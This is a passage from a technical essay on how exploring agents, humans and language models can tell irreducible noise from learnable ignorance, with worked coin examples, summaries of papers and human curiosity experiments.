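- The reconstruction error, ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖².
- A dependence term, log [p(z | x, a) / p(z)], which is zero on average only if z is independent of the situation and the action.

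For a single fair coin, z can record which side landed up, so the second network can reconstruct the outcome and both terms are zero. The dependence term matters when the outcome is learnable. Suppose the agent alternates between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. If z recorded the side, reconstruction would be perfect even if the agent had learned nothing about the coins. But z would reveal which coin the agent had flipped, and the dependence term would be 1 bit. Both terms can reach zero only when f has learned what each coin does and z carries no information about which coin was flipped.

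For coins with different biases, z can act as a random number between 0 and 1, with f predicting heads whenever z is below the coin's bias. This puts the knowledge of the biases in f and leaves only noise in z.

Jarrett and colleagues added this method to BYOL-Explore, an agent that predicts learned features of future observations. It improved exploration in difficult Atari games with sticky actions, including Montezuma's Revenge, and maintained performance in Montezuma's Revenge when sticky actions were turned off. The method needs only one additional component instead of an ensemble, but z must be able to carry all the noise in the features. Otherwise, some reconstruction error will remain and continue to attract the agent.

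### Learnable places beyond the noise

A deduction that is larger than the noise, as in the last two rows of the Mario table, turns into a penalty. The agent may then avoid a noisy place even if it has to pass through it to reach something learnable. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) address this problem in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. Their objective, based on expected free energy, is

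U = information gain − λ × expected noise.

With λ = 0.5, the fair coin scores −0.5, the coin of unknown bias scores 0.279 − 0.361 = −0.082, and a coin known to be two-headed scores 0. The two-headed coin ranks first, as it did under the earlier score of ambiguity minus information.

The reward they actually use, called PRIME, suspends the penalty when there is something new nearby:

r = V − λ log(1 + [A − αF]₊ / σ₀²).

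V is the estimated value of learning from the current action, A is the estimated noise variance, and F adds up V over the next four steps, giving later steps slightly less weight. The brackets set negative values to zero, and α and σ₀² are constants. In practice, V depends on how often the agent has tried an action. With the paper's settings, it falls from 0.235 for an untried action to 0.004 after 100 tries.

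Suppose an agent has crossed a noisy doorway 100 times, and the noise variance there is 0.25. If the next four steps beyond it are all untried, αF is 0.44, which exceeds the noise variance, so there is no penalty and the reward for crossing is 0.004. Once the agent has tried each of those steps 100 times, αF falls to 0.007 and the reward falls to −0.19. A familiar transition without noise earns about zero, so the agent now has a reason to avoid the doorway. If the first untried action were more than four steps away, the penalty would still apply, although the agent might cross anyway if it expected enough reward later.

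Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on two 10-by-10 grids. In one, the agent could catch randomly moving butterflies, and in the other it had to find the exit of a maze. PRIME caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 3.26 for RND and 1.72 for ensemble disagreement. At its best it reached the exit in 79 percent of episodes, while both other methods reached it every time. Without the look-ahead term, PRIME's results fell to 3.34 butterflies and 73 percent, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

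Neither grid contained a persistent source of noise. The butterflies disappeared when caught, and the researchers left the butterflies' positions out of the visit count, so random movement could not make a familiar place look new. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that they have not yet shown an agent actively avoiding noise. The experiments also did not test whether the look-ahead term can lead an agent through persistent noise to a learnable place beyond it.

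## Irreducible for which observer

Any agent that discounts noise will eventually decide that it has nothing more to learn from some source. The usual example is a fair coin, whose randomness *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes as intrinsic to the task. But how much uncertainty remains also depends on what data the observer can reach, what it measures, which generators it considers and how much it can compute.

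### More data or different data

Young also constructs a problem in which no amount of training data removes the agent's ignorance. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and inputs come from two regions. In region 0, every label is a fair coin flip, whatever J is. In region 1, every label equals J. The agent has to predict a label in region 1, but all its training data come from region 0 and so contain no information about J.

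The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the label in region 1. Someone who knew J would have none, so all of it is epistemic. A million training examples leave it at 1 bit because the fair flips carry no information about J, but a single label from region 1 removes it.

Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more training data, and measure it by mutual information. In this problem, the measure counts the whole bit as epistemic, while the definition excludes it. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both, and divides uncertainty into three kinds instead:

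- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data collected in a different way.

In a noisier version, labels in region 1 match J only 90 percent of the time. The table gives the average ignorance about the next label there:

| Observations | All from region 0 (bits) | All from region 1 (bits) |
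|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.531 | 0.001 |

When only a small fraction of the training examples come from region 1, ignorance about that region falls slowly. In the noiseless version, if one example in 1,000 comes from region 1, the average ignorance is 0.90 bits after 100 examples, 0.37 after 1,000 and less than 0.01 after 5,000.

The contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible by some suitable observation, not necessarily by more training data. Young accepts this but points out that common practice relies on the narrower meaning. Active-learning programs respond to high ignorance by sampling more from the same source, and researchers validate their estimates of ignorance by showing that these estimates shrink as the dataset grows.

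This problem is less serious for an agent that can choose its own observations. It would calculate an expected information gain of zero in region 0 and 1 bit in region 1, and go straight to region 1. The problem remains for an agent that cannot reach region 1 or whose model class leaves out J.

### Observations that increase ignorance

Young also gives a formula for how much an observation Z reduces ignorance about a target Y:

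reduction = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y).

The first term is the information Z gives about J. The second is the information Z would still give about J if the agent already knew Y. For a label from region 1 of the noiseless problem, the reduction is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The reduction can also be negative. Suppose two fair coins lie under covers, J is the side showing on the first, and the agent has to predict the second. Knowing J would not help, so relative to J the agent's 1 bit of uncertainty is all noise. A sensor then reports whether the two coins match. The agent still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the second coin, but knowing J would now remove it, so the whole bit is ignorance. The formula gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

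Ordinary training data can have a similar, smaller effect. In one of Young's simulations, two hypotheses gave the same curve wherever the agent had data, but differed in how much the curve's swings grew beyond that range. As the number of data points rose from 2 to 32, ignorance about a point outside the range rose from 0.017 to 0.021 bits. The added data made each hypothesis's prediction more precise, so the two predictions became easier to tell apart, but the data could not show which hypothesis was right. An agent may therefore be learning something useful even while its measured ignorance rises.

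### A coin toss with a camera

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, treat the distinction as the modeller's choice. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none.

Suppose a fair coin spins 40 times a second and someone catches it after half a second, or 20 turns. Each extra half-turn changes which side is up. A spectator who can judge the speed only to within 10 percent may be off by as much as two turns, and can do no better than guess. A high-speed camera that measures the speed to within a quarter of a percent is off by at most a twentieth of a turn. If its errors are evenly spread, it predicts about 95 percent of tosses correctly, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.286 bits, compared with 1 bit for the spectator.

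The camera gives the observer a new input, and the observer must learn how that input relates to the outcome. It reveals nothing about the coin's bias, which the observer already knew. Up to 0.714 bits of what was noise therefore becomes ignorance, which the observer can remove by studying films of earlier tosses. The camera helps less if the coin bounces on the floor. *Positivism in Newtonian Mechanics* (2024) cites a 2008 *Physics Reports* article, which found that a tossed coin follows deterministic equations but that bouncing makes its motion chaotic for a time.

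*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. While the chatbot can still ask, its uncertainty about the right answer is reducible. If it decides to stop asking, the same uncertainty counts as irreducible until it thinks of another question.

The labels are still not arbitrary, because an observer that has settled on its inputs and model class can calculate how much it expects to learn. Mislabelling also has practical consequences. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that ignorance about a factor several events share makes those events depend on one another. The chance of ten tails in a row is 1/1,024 for the fair coin but 1/11 for the coin of unknown bias. If each tail were the failure of a backup device, an engineer who treated the unknown bias as independent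 noise would underestimate by a factor of 93 the chance that all ten fail.

### Patterns that look like noise

Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 flips. An agent that assumes the flips are independent and the bias is fixed uses only the totals, 50 heads and 50 tails. It therefore calculates 0.993 bits of noise and 0.007 bits of ignorance for the next flip, the same as for a fair coin that landed heads 50 times out of 100.

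Giving the alternating pattern even a small prior probability would correct this. With a prior of one in a million, the odds would favour the pattern by about 4 to 1 after 20 flips and by nearly 5,000 to 1 after 30. But if the prior is zero, no amount of data can raise the probability. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the model class itself is adequate, and treats it as a third kind of uncertainty that the usual ignorance term leaves out.

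In *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) analyse how patterns an observer misses can look like randomness. They list several causes of apparent randomness: the observer may not know the rules, chaos may amplify small disturbances, the observer's instruments or representation of the data may hide the pattern, the data may be inaccurate or too few, or the calculation may be too hard.

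One of their examples is a sequence that endlessly repeats the 16 symbols 1010111011101110. It contains no randomness, but an observer who predicts each symbol from only the last few will see some. Counting blocks of symbols gives the apparent noise:

| Previous symbols remembered | Apparent noise per symbol (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.172 |
| 8 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.125 |
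| 12 | 0 |

To an observer who remembers 11 symbols, the next symbol looks like a fair coin flip at two places in every cycle. Remembering one more symbol removes all the uncertainty. Extending the memory from 8 symbols to 11 doesn't improve prediction at all, so an agent that looked only for gradual progress could stop before reaching 12.

Another of their sources repeats a pattern of two fair coin flips followed by a third result, which is heads if the first two differ and tails if they match. Any two neighbouring results look like independent fair flips, so remembering only the previous result does not help predict the next. An observer who knows where each group of three begins can predict every third result, which lowers the average noise from 1 bit to two-thirds of a bit per result.

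Crutchfield and Feldman's *Synchronizing to the Environment* also describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent assumes that a source has more memory than it does and so overestimates how predictable it is. For example, if an agent attributes 4 of the 16 bits in 16 fair coin flips to a pattern, it will estimate the noise at 0.75 bits per flip instead of 1.

### Noise for a limited computer

An observer may have all the data it needs and still be unable to do the calculation. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. By definition, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its output from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Efficient here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. JAX, a software library for machine learning, produces random numbers by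 encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

Such a generator resembles the television channel that plays one of 1,024 loops, except that a 256-bit seed allows 2²⁵⁶ possible sequences. An observer with unlimited computing power could rule out the seeds that don't fit the output so far. Soon after the first 256 bits, it would normally have one seed left and could predict everything that followed. A realistic observer cannot search so many seeds, so for it the output remains as unpredictable as static.

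Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define noise and structure for observers with limited computing power. They consider every probabilistic model P, written as a computer program, that runs within a time limit T on data X. The best one, P*, minimises

length of P in bits + E[log 1/P(X)].

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. For the best model, this is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that looks random to the observer. The length of the best model is the "epiplexity", the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The table shows roughly what these definitions give for a million bits of data, with an observer limited to efficient algorithms:

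| Source of a million bits | Ordinary entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Very small |
| Pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 | 1,000,000 | Very small |
| Alternating 0s and 1s, starting with either | 1 | Very small | Very small |

Finzi and colleagues prove the general result behind the second row. It holds only if pseudorandom generators exist, which requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

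Limited computing power can also give an observer more to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict any later state by applying the rules, but a limited observer may do better by learning about the shapes that emerge, such as gliders, which move across the grid in a regular way. An observer who cannot predict the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead can still learn how often it visits each kind of state.

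What counts as structure also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a deterministic simulator of market crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices has to discover how the simulator produces them, but for a learner who already has the simulator's code, the prices may contain almost no further structure.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. This is similar to rewarding learning progress, because only errors that training removes count as structure. But *Compositional Objectives* (2026) finds that the structure a good criterion extracts may not be useful, so learnable trivia remains a problem.

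### The argument that all noise is ignorance

Pierre-Simon Laplace argued two centuries ago that people use probabilities because they don't know all the causes of events. He imagined an intellect, now called Laplace's demon, that knew every force and the position of every particle and could calculate the whole future. To the demon, coin tosses, dice, turbulent air and the thermal noise in a sensor would not be random, because classical physics describes them all with deterministic equations. On this view, the label "aleatoric" only marks the limit of the observer's model.

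Some researchers accept a version of this position. *Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy* (2017) adopts a purely Bayesian view in which all uncertainty is epistemic, but acknowledges that quantum mechanics may set a hard limit on knowledge. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) teaches the usual distinction but remarks that all uncertainty is epistemic in the philosophical sense. *It's all in your head* (2026) takes a middle position, holding that probabilities always express degrees of belief, even when chance causes the uncertainty. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether more knowledge would remove the uncertainty.

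Quantum theory provides the strongest reply to the determinist. *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (Colbeck and Renner, 2010) proves that no additional information could improve quantum theory's predictions of measurement outcomes if experimenters can choose their measurements freely. The proof also assumes that quantum theory gives the correct statistics, and it represents the additional information as the result of a further measurement, as *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) objects that Colbeck and Renner do not clearly define what counts as an extension of quantum theory.

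Deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics do not help a forecaster. In Bohmian mechanics, for example, particles always have definite positions, but observers cannot know them precisely enough to beat the standard quantum predictions. A determinist can therefore call quantum uncertainty ignorance, but no known observation would remove it.

Chaos can amplify quantum uncertainty until it affects everyday objects. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate how this uncertainty grows among colliding billiard balls. It starts at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and each collision multiplies it by about 70. After about eight collisions, the uncertainty is so large that quantum theory no longer determines which ball will be hit next. Bumper cars take about 25 collisions to reach this point, and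 molecules in air or water take less than one.

They also argue that a hand-tossed coin is in effect a quantum measurement. Random molecular motion makes the timing of nerve signals uncertain by about a millisecond, and they calculate that this changes the coin's rotation by half a turn. They present this only as a plausibility argument, and it depends on a very fast spin. Their figures imply about 640 turns a second for a coin one centimetre wide. At 40 turns a second, the same timing error would change the rotation by only about 0.03 of a turn. Quantum effects in the nerves also cannot stop the camera's measurements from predicting the toss, because they affect the launch before the camera measures the coin's speed.

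Quantum physics does not explain every case of apparent randomness. Albrecht and Phillips discuss a challenge from the physicist Sean Carroll, who suggested betting on the millionth digit of π. They reply that the only randomness in such a bet comes from how people choose the digit. But someone who has not calculated the digit is still uncertain of it, even though mathematics fixes the answer. Their uncertainty comes from limited computation, as does uncertainty about the output of a pseudorandom generator.

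An exploring agent has reason to leave a source once it can expect to learn nothing more from it with its own sensors and computer. It does not have to settle whether the world is deterministic, because a demon's ability to predict the static gives the agent no reason to keep watching.

### When to look again

An agent can show that a source is not noise by finding a pattern, but it usually cannot prove that no pattern exists. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that every formal system of proof has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string needs a program longer than that. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits, but nobody could prove that a particular record has none. Finding a pattern is strong evidence against noise, because fair flips have less than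 a one in a million chance of producing a record that a program 20 bits shorter can reproduce.

Young's statistical test has the same asymmetry. If ignorance falls significantly as training data accumulate, the test rejects the hypothesis that such data can never reduce it. If ignorance stays level, the agent cannot tell whether the data are useless or learning is merely slow. The test gave the right answer in all 20 of Young's simulation runs, but it needs an accurate measure of ignorance, which standard estimates may not provide. Kirchhof and colleagues report a study of 12 methods in which the estimates of noise and ignorance rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

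The best reason to return to an apparently noisy source is a change in the agent, such as a new sensor, a longer memory or access to another region. More of the same observations would not help an agent that is stuck in Young's region 0 or remembers too little to see a pattern.

The source may also have changed, and the agent can compare the expected information from another look with what it could learn elsewhere. Suppose it believes that a screen shows static, but assigns a probability of 0.001 to one of the 1,024 known loops having replaced it. Two frames are enough for a good test, because the first identifies the only loop that could be playing and the second shows whether that loop continues. Together they have an expected information gain of 0.019 bits. Two flips of the coin of unknown bias have a higher expected gain until the agent has flipped it about 75 times. After that, checking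 the screen is the better use of two steps.

If the second frame does not fit the loop, the probability that a loop is playing falls to zero. But if a loop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of replacing the static at each step, that probability rises to about 0.001 after the agent has been away for 100 steps. As the coin offers less information, it becomes worth looking at the screen again after shorter absences. The agent should also check sooner if predicting the screen would help with a task.

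When the obstacle is computation, the agent can search a recording for a pattern without going back to the source. A computer that tests a billion seeds a second could try every 40-bit seed in about 18 minutes, but would need 585 years to try every 64-bit seed. It may be worth keeping a recording until faster computers or better algorithms are available. Trying every seed is hopeless for a well-designed generator with a 256-bit seed, so the agent loses nothing by treating its output as noise unless someone finds a weakness in the generator.

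## Whether people are drawn to noise

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that participants exploring a maze kept going back to something like a noisy television. Researchers have long assumed that people, unlike many curious machines, soon tire of noise. In other experiments, adults' choices and infants' attention depended partly on what they could learn.

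### A maze with a random region

The maze had 61 states, each shown as an image on a screen. Each image had three disks below it, and clicking one brought up another image. Three images were prizes worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Finding any prize ended an episode. Participants played five episodes and kept the prizes they found.

Six images formed a path to the prizes. On each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two trap images, whose only exit led back to the start. The third disk usually did nothing, but on the fourth image it led to a region of 50 images with no prize. One disk there always led back to the path, and the other two brought up another of the 50 images at random. A participant who knew the way could get from this region to a prize in four clicks.

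The researchers chose at random which one of the prizes each participant could realistically find. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. Participants knew that all three existed, so those who found the 2-franc prize had a reason to keep looking, while those who found the 4-franc prize did not. The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57: 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group.

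Without the random region, seeking novelty, surprise or information would each help a person avoid the traps and find a prize. The region separates the three motives:

| What the agent seeks | Reward for reaching an image | Effect of the random region |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log of the image's share of all visits so far | Stays high, because 50 images divide the visits |
| Surprise | −log of the image's probability, given the previous image and the disk | Stays at about 5.6 bits |
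| Information gain | Divergence between the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities before and after the click | Fades as the estimates settle |

Suppose a participant has seen each of the six path images ten times and each of the 50 random images twice. By Modirshanechi and colleagues' measure, a path image has a novelty of 4 bits and a random image 6.3 bits. If every count doubled, both figures would stay the same, because the measure depends on an image's share of the visits. By contrast, the count-based bonuses used in machines would shrink.

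An everyday scene can also be novel without being surprising. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a kitchen whose fridge is away for repair, seen by someone who knew about the repair.

### What the participants did

During the first episode, before anyone had found a prize, participants learned to avoid the traps. The share of their clicks in the random region also rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the episode to the second.

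In episodes 2 to 5, people with a smaller prize searched for longer and spent a larger share of their time in the random region. Both measures had a correlation of about −0.5 with the value of the prize. The 2-franc group searched for as long in the last episode as in the second. The evidence for no trend in this group is moderate, since it comes from four episodes for each of 21 people, and the data were only 3.7 times as probable without a trend as with one.

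Persistent searching alone does not show that people are attracted to noise. A participant who found 2 francs in every episode earned 10 francs, but would have earned 18 by switching to the 4-franc prize from the second episode onwards. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it made economic sense for the 2-franc group to keep searching, but argue that the group searched the random region too much.

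The 4-franc group is a better test because its members had no better prize to find. Some of them still spent time in the random region, though less than the other groups did. The true effect may have been larger, because the researchers excluded four people as inattentive for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, and they may have taken so many actions because they stayed a long time among the random images.

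After the experiment, participants drew a map by connecting images from the maze. At least 75 percent drew any given link on the path correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. Most therefore knew the way to the prize by the end, so they probably did not wander only because they were lost. About 28 percent also linked the path to the one random image on the sheet, and half of these people had never experienced that transition. None linked the same point on the path to an image that had not been in the maze.

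The maps do not show whether participants knew that the region was random. The maps included only one of the region's 50 images, and the instructions said that the researchers could not tell participants whether the maze was deterministic. An information seeker might also need a long time to discover the randomness. The region offered 101 random choices, two on each image and one at the entrance. After 300 random clicks, someone trying to learn each choice separately would have tried each about three times.

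To distinguish between motives, the researchers fitted four learning algorithms to the participants' choices. Three combined money with a different intrinsic reward (novelty, surprise or information gain), and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. The researchers fitted each algorithm to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty algorithm best described most people's choices, both overall and within each prize group, and the information-gain algorithm came second. The novelty algorithm predicted more than 40 percent of individual clicks in the first episode and more than 60 percent in the last, compared with 33 percent by chance.

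The novelty model had 27 adjustable parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe such models as summaries of the data more than theories of the mind, and they do not claim that people compute novelty this way. They also point out that clicking through the region was more like changing channels than watching grey static, and they compare it to endless scrolling on social media. The comparison with scrolling is imperfect, because a new video may teach or entertain the viewer, while the order of the random images contained nothing to learn.

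### Other evidence for novelty seeking

Xu and colleagues had earlier studied 12 people in a smaller maze with no random region. Participants took an average of 118 actions to find the goal for the first time, compared with about 10,000 for random clicking. Novelty seeking explained their exploration better than surprise seeking or uncertainty seeking. It was also a good strategy in that maze, because the images nearest the goal were the ones participants had seen least. People may therefore have a habit of seeking novelty that works well in most places but misleads them near a source of varied noise.

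Novelty can attract people even when they have reason to expect a worse result. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that gave a reward half the time or a new one that gave a reward 20 percent of the time. Although their earlier experience favoured the familiar option, they chose the new one in more than 40 percent of trials. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* separated the novelty of an option's appearance from uncertainty about the option, and found that novelty alone increased exploration in young children.

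### Choosing what to learn

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose between things they could learn and something they could not. The online task had four families of monsters. On each turn, a participant chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and was told whether the guess was right.

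In the easiest family, one visible feature varied, and it determined the answer. In the next, two features varied but only one mattered. In the third, the answer depended on a combination of both. In the fourth, the computer chose the answer at random every time, so each guess had a 50% chance of being right. The researchers did not tell participants that this family was random.

Everyone practised 15 times with each family and then made 250 free choices, for a flat payment of $1. The analysis covered 382 people in two groups. The researchers asked one group to learn as much as possible about all four families and announced a test, while the other group could do as it liked. The table gives the percentage of free choices that went to each family:

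| Family | Told to learn (196 people) | Free to choose (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| Irrelevant feature added | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Combination of features | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Random | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The people who were trying to learn chose the random family more than any other, about 92 times out of 250, even though nobody could learn it. The instructions may have encouraged this by implying that all four families could be learned. The other group chose the random family about as often as expected by chance.

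The evidence for learning progress comes from models of individual choices. Ten and colleagues gave each family a value that depended on the person's share of correct guesses over the last 15 attempts and on the change in that share between the earlier and later parts of those attempts. A model with both terms fitted better than a model with either alone for 71 percent of the people told to learn and 74 percent of the others.

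Ten and colleagues then compared people whose choices mainly followed progress with people who mainly sought out families where they made many mistakes. After about 80 choices, the mistake seekers increasingly turned to the random family. By the end, 64 percent of the progress followers had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of the mistake seekers. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers sorted people by the same choices that determined how much practice they got with each family.

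The measure of progress also counts a fall in performance as progress, a flaw discussed earlier for machines. Someone guessing at random shows an average change of about 0.14 between the two parts by chance, while someone who always answers correctly shows none. A person who followed this measure exactly would therefore prefer the random family to one they had mastered, though they would prefer a family in which they were improving quickly to both.

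### Infants and moderate surprise

In *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012), 42 infants aged seven to eight months watched a series of boxes, each of which repeatedly opened to reveal either a toy or nothing. The probability of a toy was fixed for each box but differed between boxes. The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal observer (its surprisal) and recorded when the infant looked away for more than a second.

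The observer started with the same beliefs as someone with the coin of unknown bias. After four appearances and no absences, another appearance has a probability of 5/6 and a surprisal of 0.26 bits, while an empty box has a surprisal of 2.58 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when surprisal was very low or very high, and least likely at about 1.25 bits.

In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes and showed the same pattern more strongly. An increase of one standard deviation in squared surprisal raised the chance of looking away by 5 percent with one box and by 31 percent with three.

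Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting attention on events that are too simple or too complex. But their measure, surprisal, does not separate noise from information. The infants' preferred level was 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42. A box that behaves like a fair coin stays close to that level, at 1 bit per opening, however long they have watched it. An infant whose attention depended only on surprisal would therefore find this pure noise quite interesting.

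Francesco Poli and colleagues measured learning more directly in 2020. They showed infants sequences in which a cue preceded a target, and used a model of an ideal learner to calculate how surprising each event was, how predictable the sequence was and how much the event improved the learner's knowledge. Infants were more likely to look away once a sequence offered little further learning progress, but surprise and predictability also helped to explain their behaviour.

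### When novelty is a good guide

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that the best form of curiosity depends on the environment. They imagine an agent that will later need to respond correctly to some of the things it can study now. If it has studied an item h times, its chance of knowing the right response is

c = 1 − e^(−γh),

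where γ is the speed at which it learns that item. The total value of its knowledge is the sum of pc over all items, where p is the chance that an item will come up later. Curiosity about an item should match the rate at which further study increases this value:

curiosity = pγe^(−γh).

If past encounters say nothing about the future, p is the same for every item and curiosity is highest for new ones. If familiar items are more likely to come up again, p rises with h and curiosity peaks at moderate confidence. The table shows both cases for γ = 0.5, with curiosity in arbitrary units:

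| Times studied | Confidence | Curiosity, future unrelated to past | Curiosity, familiar items likely to recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Dubey and Griffiths ran an experiment with 253 people and 40 trivia questions. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and could then wait ten seconds to reveal it, before a paid quiz on ten of the questions. When they knew the quiz would favour questions they felt confident about, they were most likely to reveal answers they were moderately sure of. When they knew every question was equally likely to appear, they preferred to reveal the answers they were least sure of.

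In another experiment, 209 people practised three games of different difficulty. They spent most of their guesses on the medium game, but switched to the hardest when they had already practised more or when that game had an 80 percent chance of appearing in the bonus round.

For pure noise, γ is zero, so an agent that knows this should not be curious about it. But people must estimate γ from experience. Until they have evidence that a new item is unlearnable, they may reasonably expect it to be about as learnable as anything else, in which case the formula predicts more curiosity about novel items. The formula can therefore explain why people visit a source of noise without assuming that they value noise.

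This account also suggests why Ten and colleagues' two groups behaved differently. The announced test covered all four families equally, so people preparing for it had reason to study the one they knew least, which was the random family. They would have left it only after concluding that they could not learn it.

### Whether the findings conflict

People spent a good deal of time on something unlearnable in both the maze and the monster task, but the two studies explain their choices differently. Novelty described choices best in the maze, followed by information gain, while learning progress improved the description of choices among the monsters. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their maze result to hold for any measure of information gain that fades with experience, including learning progress. However, Ten and colleagues found that learning progress still mattered when they added familiarity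 to their model.

Differences between the tasks could explain this. In the maze, people could hope to find a larger prize, and someone looking for an undiscovered prize should go where they have been least. The reward in the monster task was the same whatever people chose.

The maze also required a chain of clicks with no sign of progress, whereas each guess about a monster brought immediate feedback. After 30 guesses about the random family, participants could see that they were still right only about half the time. People in the maze had no such score, but they may have felt they were making progress, since each new image without a prize seemed to rule out one more hiding place. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues propose in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that people can estimate progress from what they know about a task, even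 before their performance changes.

People weren't told which option was random in either task, but they could work it out more easily in the monster task, because the random family had its own icon, while the random region of the maze looked like the rest of it. People's choices probably depend on what they believe they can learn. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites research by Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo in which curiosity depended partly on whether people expected to learn something from exploring further.

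The argument for discounting noise applies only to an agent that has recognised a source as noise, and neither experiment showed that its participants had. A more direct test would be to tell half the participants in the maze that the region is random and contains no prize. If they then stayed away, the original visitors probably hoped to find a prize there or didn't know the region was random. If they kept returning even after finding the 4-franc prize, that would be much stronger evidence that variety attracts people even when they know they can't learn anything from it.

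## Separating ignorance from ambiguity in language models

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. If the request is to name a city in France, the variety is harmless because many answers are right. If the question is where an obscure clockmaker was born, only one answer is right, and the variety shows that the model lacks that fact. Suppose that to both questions the model answers Paris half the time, Lyon 30 percent of the time and Marseille 20 percent of the time. The entropy is 1.49 bits in each case, so the spread of answers does not show which ones to trust.

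Here the generator is whatever produces the answers the model learns to predict, such as a group of experts. Ambiguity is the variation in the experts' answers, and it counts as noise. Ignorance is the model's uncertainty about what the experts would say.

### Predicting pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained models to predict two experts' independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second with the first as input. If the model already predicts accurately how often people name each French city, a first answer of Lyon doesn't change its prediction for the second. But if it can't predict where the clockmaker was born, an expert's answer of Lyon makes the same answer from the second expert almost certain. In the same way, seeing one head changes the prediction for the unknown coin but not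 for the fair one.

Johnson and colleagues call this use of the first answer "cheating". To measure it, they compare the probability of an answer y before and after the model sees y as the first answer:

confidence = p(y) / p(y again, after y)

variance = p(y) × [p(y again, after y) − p(y)]

| Question | Answer | Probability at first | Probability after seeing it once | Confidence | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
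| Name a city in France | Lyon | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Where was the clockmaker born? | Lyon | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| How does the fair coin land? | Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| How does the unknown coin land? | Heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |

The last figure, 1/12, is the variance of the unknown coin's bias under a flat prior.

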